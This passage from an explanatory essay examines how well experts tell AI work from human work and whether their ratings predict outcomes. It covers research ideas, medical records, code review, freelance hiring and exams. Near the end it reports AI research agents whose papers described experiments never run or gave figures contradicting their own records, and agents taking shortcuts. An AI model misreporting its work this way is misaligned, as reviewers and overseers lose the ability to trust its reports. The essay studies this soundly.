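The same calculation gives a much weaker bound for the admissions essays. Their gap of 0.35 on a seven-point scale implies a TV of at least 0.06 and a best possible accuracy of at least 53%. That lower bound is below the 56% the readers achieved.

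In one part of Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, expert judges preferred the AI text in 62% of its pairings with human work. A judge who always called the preferred text "AI" would therefore be right 62% of the time. The same judges might score only 50% when asked directly which text was by AI, because they don't know that their preference predicts the answer.

We can also estimate how well somebody could do with one work at a time. According to Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one is at most

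½ + TV − TV²/2

A judge who scores each work and prefers the higher-scoring one is a detector of this kind, so the same limit applies to the win rate. A win rate of 62% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.13, and a distance of 0.13 allows about 56% accuracy in identifying the origin of single works. The limit doesn't strictly hold when both works in a pair respond to the same prompt, because their scores are then related.

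A steady preference proves that the judges perceived some difference, even if their attributions were no better than chance. To show that a 62% win rate reflects a steady preference, the evaluator needs about 67 independent pairs, enough for the 95% margin of error to exclude 50%. The evaluator must also randomise the order of the works, because a habit of choosing whichever comes first could otherwise look like a preference for AI.

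Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found that participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones but liked the AI images more. This preference may partly reflect which images the researchers selected, but the participants certainly did not see all the images as alike.

Judges may perceive a difference between AI and human work even if the average scores are equal or the win rate is 50%. If every AI essay scored 5, while half the human essays scored 3 and half scored 7, the averages would be equal and each side would win half the pairs. Yet anyone who knew the pattern could identify the origin of every essay from its score. Likewise, if half the judges always preferred AI work and the other half always preferred human work, the overall win rate would be 50%, although every judge could perceive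 the difference.

### When judges do worse than chance

Judges sometimes think AI work is more human than actual human work. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), 1,634 people, mostly with little experience of poetry, each judged whether ten poems were written by a human or by AI. Half were by a well-known poet, such as Chaucer, Dickinson or Plath, and half were written by ChatGPT 3.5 in that poet's style. The participants were right 46.6% of the time. If we treat the 16,340 judgments as independent, that is too far below 50% to be chance.

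A bias towards answering "human" can't explain this. With equal numbers of AI and human works, someone who called everything human would be right exactly half the time. As Laubrock points out, a bias shifts the criterion for all texts alike, so sensitivity below zero means that the judge's evidence is in the wrong order, with AI texts looking more human than the human ones. (With unequal numbers, bias alone can take accuracy below 50%, which is a good reason to report d′ as well.)

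The likely cause is that people took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a person had written it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, which used ten of the poems, the AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. By the formula above, somebody who knew how the ratings differed could have named the origin of these poems at least 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 230 participants who had rated each poem and then guessed its author without any information. For each extra point they gave a poem, participants were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. If that also holds for differences between poems, a one-point advantage would lead people to call the AI poems human about 11.5 percentage points more often than the human poems, and their accuracy would be about 44%.

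The same habit appeared in the picture test, where Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between respondents and between pictures. The increase was almost the same for AI and human pictures. AI made 56% of the favourites and 52% of the other pictures, so liking a picture was not evidence of a human artist. Respondents chose their favourite after guessing who made each picture, so believing that a picture was human may also have made them like it more. This can't fully explain the result for the poems, which people rated before guessing, although they may already have formed a private guess.

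Conversation can mislead judges even more. In a version of the Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released in 2025, interrogators chatted with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, when researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Reversing every answer would have made them right 73% of the time, which means GPT-4.5 was quite easy to distinguish from a person, but the interrogators had the wrong idea of what a person sounds like.

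Without the character instructions, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time. Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models did well because they made mistakes as a human would.

*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a replication with 205 new participants in which interrogators still took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time after a longer, fifteen-minute chat. This is compatible with the positive sensitivity that Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-5, because they had not told the model to imitate a person.

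People make similar errors with faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), two groups of ordinary viewers had a d′ of about −0.49 and −0.47, where 0 is chance. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 0.02, which is near chance but clearly better than the ordinary viewers. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 37 children correctly classified 43% of faces and 47% of texts, both below chance.

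An AI judge's accuracy can also depend on how the question is worded. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare its own model's answers, which were usually longer, with human ones. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer both when asked to find the AI answer (d′ = 0.79) and when asked to find the human one (d′ = −1.11). An evaluator who pooled the two tasks might have concluded that GPT-4 was guessing.

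### Why a result near 50% doesn't prove that works are indistinguishable

In the five-minute test, interrogators picked another model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, as the human 56% of the time, which UC San Diego calls "statistically indistinguishable" from the people it was compared with. This means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and small studies rarely detect one even when it exists.

If 11 of a study's 20 independent judgments are correct, the observed accuracy is 55%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√20, or 22 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%, so the study can't rule out that the judges are usually right or usually wrong.

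The published studies are often small. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (2025), expert graders marked answers to medical-school questions written by students or Microsoft's Copilot. They named the source correctly in 36 of 68 cases, or 53%. Even if all 68 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be 12 points, so accuracy might be as high as 65%. One grader identified every source correctly. On most questions, the AI answers scored at least as high as the students'.

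To run an equivalence test, researchers decide how far judges' accuracy must be from 50% to matter, say five percentage points. They test two hypotheses, that accuracy is 45% or lower and that it is 55% or higher, and claim equivalence only if they reject both. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

The number of independent judgments required is about

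n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / δ²

where δ is the margin, here 0.05. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when accuracy is 50%. One 1.645 sets the error rate of the tests, and the other gives the study 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of demonstrating equivalence if accuracy is exactly 50%. The result is about 1,080 judgments. A ten-point margin needs about 270, and a two-point margin about 6,800.

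These numbers are best-case estimates. If the true accuracy were 52%, well inside the five-point margin, a study of 1,080 judgments would have only about a 63% chance of demonstrating equivalence. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. If each judge makes m judgments with correlation ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the study would need about 1,570 judgments from 157 people. Judgments about the same work are also related, so researchers need plenty of different works.

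In a large study, accuracy can differ significantly from chance and still be equivalent to it within the chosen margin. If we treat the 16,340 poetry judgments as independent, the 90% interval runs from about 46.0% to 47.2%, which excludes 50% but is within five points of it. The word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title is therefore defensible if it means that readers' guesses about authorship were close to chance, but not if it means that the poems seemed alike, since readers rated the AI poems about a point higher.

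An equivalence test on attribution can't show whether scores differ. Researchers who want to claim that experts rate AI and human work equally need a separate equivalence test on the scores, with the margin set in points, and even that would show only that the average scores are close.

### When some of the "human" work is by AI

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. The human baseline, the set of human-made works with which evaluators compare AI works, may be contaminated with AI work that nobody declared. Work from before modern chatbots, such as Chaucer's poems or the 2019 admissions essays, avoids this problem, but newer work may not. Laubrock acknowledges that there is no way to tell whether individual students used AI to write their chat messages.

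Suppose a share c of the human baseline is really AI work (this c has nothing to do with the criterion). Let μ_A be the average score of AI work and μ_H the average score of work that people really wrote. The average of the baseline is then (1 − c)μ_H + cμ_A. Subtracting this from μ_A gives

measured gap = (1 − c)(μ_A − μ_H) = (1 − c) × true gap

Win rates shrink towards 50% in the same way. In a share c of the pairs, AI work is really competing with other AI work and wins half the time, so if w is the true win rate,

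measured win rate = (1 − c)w + c/2

If 20% of the human baseline is actually AI work, a true gap of 1.25 points will appear as 1.00, and a true win rate of 62% as 59.6%. Attribution accuracy also shrinks towards 50%. A judge who recognised every AI text would be marked wrong on 20% of the texts labelled human, and so would score 90% instead of 100%.

If the human baseline includes some AI work, researchers are more likely to conclude wrongly that AI and human work are equivalent. A true attribution accuracy of 56% is outside a five-point margin around chance (50%), but if 20% of the baseline is AI work, the measured accuracy would be 54.8%, which is inside the margin. Real differences are also harder to detect, because if 30% of the baseline is AI work, the measured gap shrinks to 70% of its true size and a study needs about twice as many judgments to find it with the same power.

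An evaluator who knows the contamination rate, c, can divide the measured gap by 1 − c to recover the true gap. Evaluators usually don't know c, but a plausible range for it still bounds the true gap. If the measured gap is 0.40 points and contamination is between zero and 30%, the true gap is between 0.40 and 0.57 points, before allowing for sampling error.

The formula assumes that the works labelled AI are by AI, that judges score each work on its own, and that undeclared AI work is on average as good as declared AI work. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because someone who secretly uses AI may have a better model, choose the best of several drafts or edit the result. Suppose genuine human work averages 5.0 and declared AI work 5.5, but undeclared AI work averages 8.0 and makes up 20% of the baseline. The baseline then averages 5.6, so human work seems to beat declared AI work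 by 0.1 points when it actually trails by 0.5.

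## Do high scores from experts predict how the work turns out?

A gap in scores shows that judges perceived some difference between AI and human work, but not that the higher-scoring work is better. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare the scores with what happened later. They seldom do this because they have to wait for results and pay for them. A Stanford team made one thorough attempt in two studies of ideas for AI research.

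### Rating the ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one project proposal each. The writers had ten days and earned $300 each, and the five best ideas each earned a $1,000 bonus. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 5% or so in a tournament. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, so that a researcher could test one within three months.

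Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 blind reviews of AI and human proposals and rated the AI ideas significantly more novel. Better prose can't easily explain this, because every proposal followed the same template and a language model had rewritten them all in one style. In a small test, experts correctly identified whether a rewritten proposal came from an AI or a human 50% of the time.

### Carrying them out

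In the second study, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. AI generated 24 of the ideas, and people wrote the other 19. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without learning its source. They could change experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight experts, who didn't know the sources either, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

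| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones, and scores for AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four before anyone tested them, but lower afterwards.

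We can be more confident that the early reviews overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas ended up ahead. When Si and colleagues counted each later review as a separate observation, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when the researchers used one average score per idea, none of the differences was significant. The AI ideas' overall lead of 0.79 points became a deficit of 0.56, so if the later scores are correct, the early reviews overrated AI ideas by 1.35 points relative to human ones.

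The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the human ideas, which is a possible objection to the comparison. However, reviewers gave both sets of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

### Picking the winners

Human ideas kept their average scores on three of the four measures, but reviewers could still have been wrong about which human ideas would succeed. If three ideas score 4, 5 and 6 and later turn out to deserve 6, 5 and 4, the average is correct even though the ranking is reversed.

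Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between early and late scores. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 and −0.32, so the AI ideas that early reviewers found more exciting tended, if anything, to get lower excitement scores later.

These figures are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.57. Unreliable scores also weaken the observed correlation, and the ideation study had only about two reviews per idea. If the early averages had a reliability of 0.5 and the later ones 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.30 (0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7)). The early scores may therefore have been moderately useful for ranking ideas, but the study provides no good evidence that they were.

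Experts also struggle to predict how well other people's published ideas work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked five specialists per topic which idea in each pair had performed better on standard tests. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The margin of error is about 15 points, so the specialists may have had some skill, but probably not much.

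The individual specialists agreed with their majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. This figure overstates their agreement because each specialist's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average.

The descriptions did contain clues to the results. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right on 64% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. Training on thousands of known outcomes evidently helped, and few human reviewers get that kind of practice.

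Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the two-stage study with newer models and human researchers doing the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models proposed the ideas and tested them. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, beat the standard solution on each of two training tasks. This shows that some ideas from newer models work, but no experts had rated them beforehand, so we don't know whether experts would have chosen the right ones. The experiment also shows that a project can fail for reasons other than a bad idea. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run.

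### What reviewers could see afterwards

The early reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" worked little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which the early reviewers had mostly overlooked.

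Some of the proposals could not have worked as written. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, and no human ideas did. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

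An AI system can propose an expensive experiment as easily as a cheap one. Both the AI and the human writers were told to keep projects within three months, but the humans were better at proposing something feasible. An expert used to human proposals may assume that the author has already considered whether the plan is practical.

### The second verdict was also an opinion

An outcome check tests the work without relying on a judge's impression, such as by running an experiment or checking a proof by computer. Si and colleagues had the experiments run, but then asked another panel of experts to judge the projects. They needed a panel because the projects ranged from social bias to mathematics, so no single test could compare them all, and because no test can measure whether a finding is exciting. The effectiveness score comes closest to an outcome check, because reviewers based it on how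 the method performed against established ones.

The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty, which is harder to interpret because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. The later reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, so both the AI and human ideas had had time to become less new, yet the human ideas lost almost nothing. Perhaps a full paper made it easier to recognise an existing method, or perhaps poor results made reviewers less generous about everything.

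Some evidence suggests that early reviewers missed existing methods. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals, generated with code that Si and colleagues had released. The others were four sample proposals from the ideation study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. When an expert reported that a document's method was copied or substantially borrowed, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier work's authors, who confirmed the report for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total rises to 18, or 36%, if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors.

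Two of the four samples from the ideation study were among the confirmed cases. One described a "resonance graph" where an earlier paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched that paper step by step. The study's blind reviewers had not noticed. They had to score novelty, and a reviewer who can't recall a similar paper will tend to call an idea novel, whereas someone who has to name the source will keep searching.

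Such an instruction can also make people see copying that isn't there. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the experts' similarity scores by two or more points on a five-point scale, and they too might be quick to recognise their own work in other people's. The study had no human proposals for comparison, so we can't tell whether AI borrows more than people do. But the confirmed cases are public, so anyone can compare the documents. These cases show that a blind panel's high novelty score is weak evidence of novelty if nobody on the panel was looking for a source.

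### Judges who know the problem

Reviewers who have spent months on the same question may also find more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

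The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was worse. One tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and there were only two papers. But the agents' own AI reviewers, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, so a developer relying on it alone would have been misled.

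Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked collaborators to predict what would happen. Ten of 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts a skilled researcher would not, but nine of 11 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

Even a reader who knows the subject well can't find every fault in a finished paper. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The papers looked like real follow-ups, but 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A reviewer without those records would have had little chance of noticing either problem. Kirgis and colleagues, however,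 inspected their agents' logs and code and found no sign of misrepresented results.

### Better medical records, similar recoveries

One medical trial lets us compare expert ratings with patient outcomes, although its AI assisted clinicians and did not replace them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without suggestions from GPT-4o.

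Experts then assessed the records of 2,000 consultations in a review that the medical information service epocrates describes as blinded. With AI assistance, the odds that the experts would find a decision appropriate were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval is compatible with anything from a useful benefit to a slight harm.

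The experts may still have been right. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and better care might matter more after the first two weeks. Simulations suggested that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death. Alternatively, the AI may mainly have led officers to write better records. The trial found no clear difference in how they prescribed antibiotics or antimalarial drugs, though these comparisons involved few patients. Experts also decided which cases counted as treatment failures, so this outcome wasn't wholly independent of expert judgment.

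### Code that stayed in place

The results in software are more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management wanted to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them. The company still accepted most changes, though the acceptance rate fell from 91% to 85%.

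The share of code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had been fooled by plausible but faulty code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The stable reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers judged well. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Acceptance came to depend less on expert judgment, so the reversal rate reflects the whole system, including automated reviewers and the developers themselves.

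Other companies seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. By June 2026, their human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the rate for all code in early 2024. For changes made without AI, the rate had fallen to 46%.

The reversal rate can also mislead when output is growing quickly. Some of a month's reversals undo changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were made, so reversals can fall as a share of all changes even if quality stays the same. Developers also rarely reverse a change because it will be hard to maintain in three years. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss such maintenance problems, as well as many defects.

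### When a first impression is good enough

Experience doesn't improve people's predictions much if they seldom discover which ones were wrong. Code reviewers can sometimes learn from their mistakes, because a bad change may break something within hours and the reviewer who approved it will probably hear about it. Someone who reviews research ideas may wait a year for the result, and will almost never find out whether the ideas they rejected would have worked, because nobody carries them out.

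A first impression is also more reliable when mistakes are visible on the page, as in a mathematical proof, or easy to look up, as with a nonexistent dataset. An invented experiment can look exactly like a real one, and choosing more careful experts won't help unless they can see the code and records.

Finding out how work turns out can cost far more than asking experts to rate it. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each early review, so two reviews of an idea cost $50. Carrying out an idea cost about $2,660 in wages and bonus, more than 50 times as much, before computing and the later reviews. Running a program's existing tests costs almost nothing, so evaluators have little reason to rely on an expert's impression of whether it passes. When checks are expensive, evaluators can check a random sample and use the results to correct the other ratings. The sample should include both AI and human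 work, because the early reviewers in the Stanford study overrated one much more than the other.

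## What do grades and application scores now say about the person who submitted the work?

A reviewer of research ideas mainly wants to know whether an idea is good. Examiners, admissions officers and employers usually care more about the person who submitted a document than about the document itself. Their conclusions about that person can be wrong even if they judge the document perfectly.

### Why good writing used to reveal ability

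In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how something of no direct use to an employer can still show whom to hire, if able people can produce it more easily than others can. Economists have mostly applied his signalling model to education, but it also fits writing.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and half are not, and any of them would gain $50 if the employer thought they were able. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes $20 worth of an able applicant's time, because they grasp the task quickly, and $60 worth of a less able applicant's. Able applicants would gain $30 overall by writing one and the others would lose $10, so only the able applicants write one. An employer who receives a tailored letter can therefore conclude that the sender is able.

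If AI cuts the cost to $1 for everyone, all the applicants send tailored letters. The employer then learns nothing about ability from receiving one, because it already knew that half the applicants were able. The signal can also fail well before writing becomes free. If a tool only halved the two costs, to $10 and $30, a less able applicant could already gain by sending a letter.

Real signals are noisier. If half of applicants are able, and 80% of them but only 20% of the others send a tailored letter, then 80% of tailored letters come from able people. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the figure drops to 51%, even if the employer rates every letter correctly. An untailored letter would still be a bad sign, since only a third of the people who sent one would be able, but only 7.5% of applicants would send one.

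### What happened on a freelance hiring site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model compare proposals with job posts on nine criteria, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Five criteria concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. These counted double, but were set to zero if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The total was rescaled to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely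 as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal produced a more tailored one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on a proposal.

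| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value to employers of one more standard deviation | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per standard deviation | About 5 percentage points | None detected |

Proposal scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer use that difference to predict who would do the job well. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.88, and among these, the ones workers had spent longer on tended to score lower.

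Before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point rise in the share of jobs that ended in five stars. Afterwards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the smaller sample (1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 earlier) doesn't explain the change. A more serious problem is that we have results only for people who got the job, and someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had another strength. But that problem was probably worse before ChatGPT, when employers relied on proposals more, so it can't easily account for the decline either.

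Employers in 2024 were still giving tailoring some weight, though it had stopped predicting success. They may simply have been slow to adjust.

### A simulated market without proposals

Those changes were observed, but Galdin and Silbert's estimates of which workers gain and lose come from a simulation. They fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals and let employers choose by price, reputation, country and time of arrival. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

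Employers in the simulation can no longer tell which applicants are more able. Able workers tend to need higher wages, so they lose out when applicants can compete only on wages. Average wages fall by 5%, which roughly makes up for the weaker workers employers hire and leaves employers slightly better off.

The 19% and 14% are estimates for a hypothetical market in which proposals carry no information and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT, not measurements of whom employers hired in 2024. The model also estimates each worker's ability indirectly, from the price and effort the worker chose. This assumes that able workers find it easier to tailor proposals, and if that assumption is wrong, the percentages may be wrong too.

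### Employers turned to work histories

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examined the April 2023 launch of the site's AI writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs. It measured tailoring by how many important words a cover letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

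Employers could not see who had used the tool. Even for letters written without it, the link between the letter and callbacks weakened by 36%, so workers who wrote their own letters got less credit for them (though some may have used ChatGPT instead). The tool most improved the letters of people who had previously written generic ones, which is how a signal loses its meaning in Spence's model.

When deciding whom to contact, employers gave 22% more weight than before to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site. A reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but people who have never had a job on the site haven't built one. They sent about a fifth of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later data.

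Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion. This is compatible with the simulation, which mainly predicts that different people get hired, with total hiring only 1.5% lower. The simulation also predicts lower wages, which is harder to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' finding that pay did not change. However, they followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and employers were still reading letters.

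### Invented students in real exams

Universities have a similar problem with work that students do at home. The best-known test, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024), is now dated because it used GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. The researchers created accounts for 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 exam papers under their names, all written entirely by GPT-4. The papers were for five modules that required either short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers deleted reference lists and added some formatting, but otherwise left the answers unchanged. The markers did not know about the experiment.

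Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI papers, so 94% went undetected. Only two of those concerns mentioned AI. On average, the AI papers scored about five marks out of 100 higher than real students' papers, or just over half a grade. The exception was a final-year module in which the AI papers scored lower than most students' papers, but that module had only three AI papers.

The 94% can't be compared with attribution accuracy, because nobody asked these markers to judge whether a student or an AI wrote each paper, and we don't know how many real students they wrongly suspected. Undeclared AI use by real students may also have narrowed the measured gap.

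### Blind marking since 2025

*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with students who had little chance to use it because their exams were supervised and closed-book. The researchers copied answers from a 2025 version of ChatGPT by hand into 40 scripts and mixed these with the students' papers for eight first-year exams. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of this when they began marking. ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the students 69.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's averages ranged from 86.2 in multivariable calculus to 53.8 in integration, where it lost marks for assuming results that students normally learn in their third year.

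The students' marks also show how much supervised exams can reveal about a person. If each student's marks in the eight exams had been unrelated, high and low marks would have partly cancelled out, and the students' averages would have had a standard deviation of about 6. It was 15.1, because students who did well in one exam tended to do well in the others. The exams measured something lasting about each student, though it could be skill at exams as well as understanding of mathematics.

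*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam taken by 42 people and eight AI models. The examiners did not know that any candidate was an AI. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the people 12.04, a difference well within the margin of error for such small groups. Three of the models and 15 of the people reached the usual pass mark of 15. The best models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored 20, one mark less than the best human candidate.

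An answer's score could depend more on the examiner than on the writer. On one question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave three such answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The official marking rules did not cover this case. American law professors also disagreed when 17 of them graded the same essays without a scoring guide. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.58 for a single professor's grade, which means that differences between the essays accounted for roughly 58% of the variation in grades.

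Grades for AI answers at American law schools have risen a long way. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) describes early blind grading at the University of Minnesota in which ChatGPT averaged about a C+. At the University of Maryland, professors found that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. In spring 2025, they graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students, and it received three A+s and nothing below a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025).

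A year later, GPT-5.5 received grades from A+ to B+ at Maryland. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes the professors' suggestion that progress may have levelled off. Eight exams a year are too few to show that, and a model that already gets A+s has little room to improve on a grading curve. The professors also set up the experiment themselves, so the results are weaker evidence than blind marking would be. But even a B from AI undermines an unsupervised exam, because a student who knows nothing could submit the same answer and get the same grade.

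AI does much worse on some assignments than on others. In *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content* (Wani, Liem and colleagues, 2026), markers graded student and ChatGPT work from courses in digital health and health information management without knowing which was which. The ChatGPT work averaged 88% on the objective questions in a quiz and 7% on questions that required assigning exact medical codes to a case. The study included only 18 pieces of AI work, all from old models (GPT-4 and o1 Preview).

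ChatGPT's most telling result was 69% for a reflective assignment, in which students describe what they learned on a work placement. The markers noticed that its reflections contained little personal detail, but still gave respectable marks to these accounts of invented experiences.

### Personal statements and references

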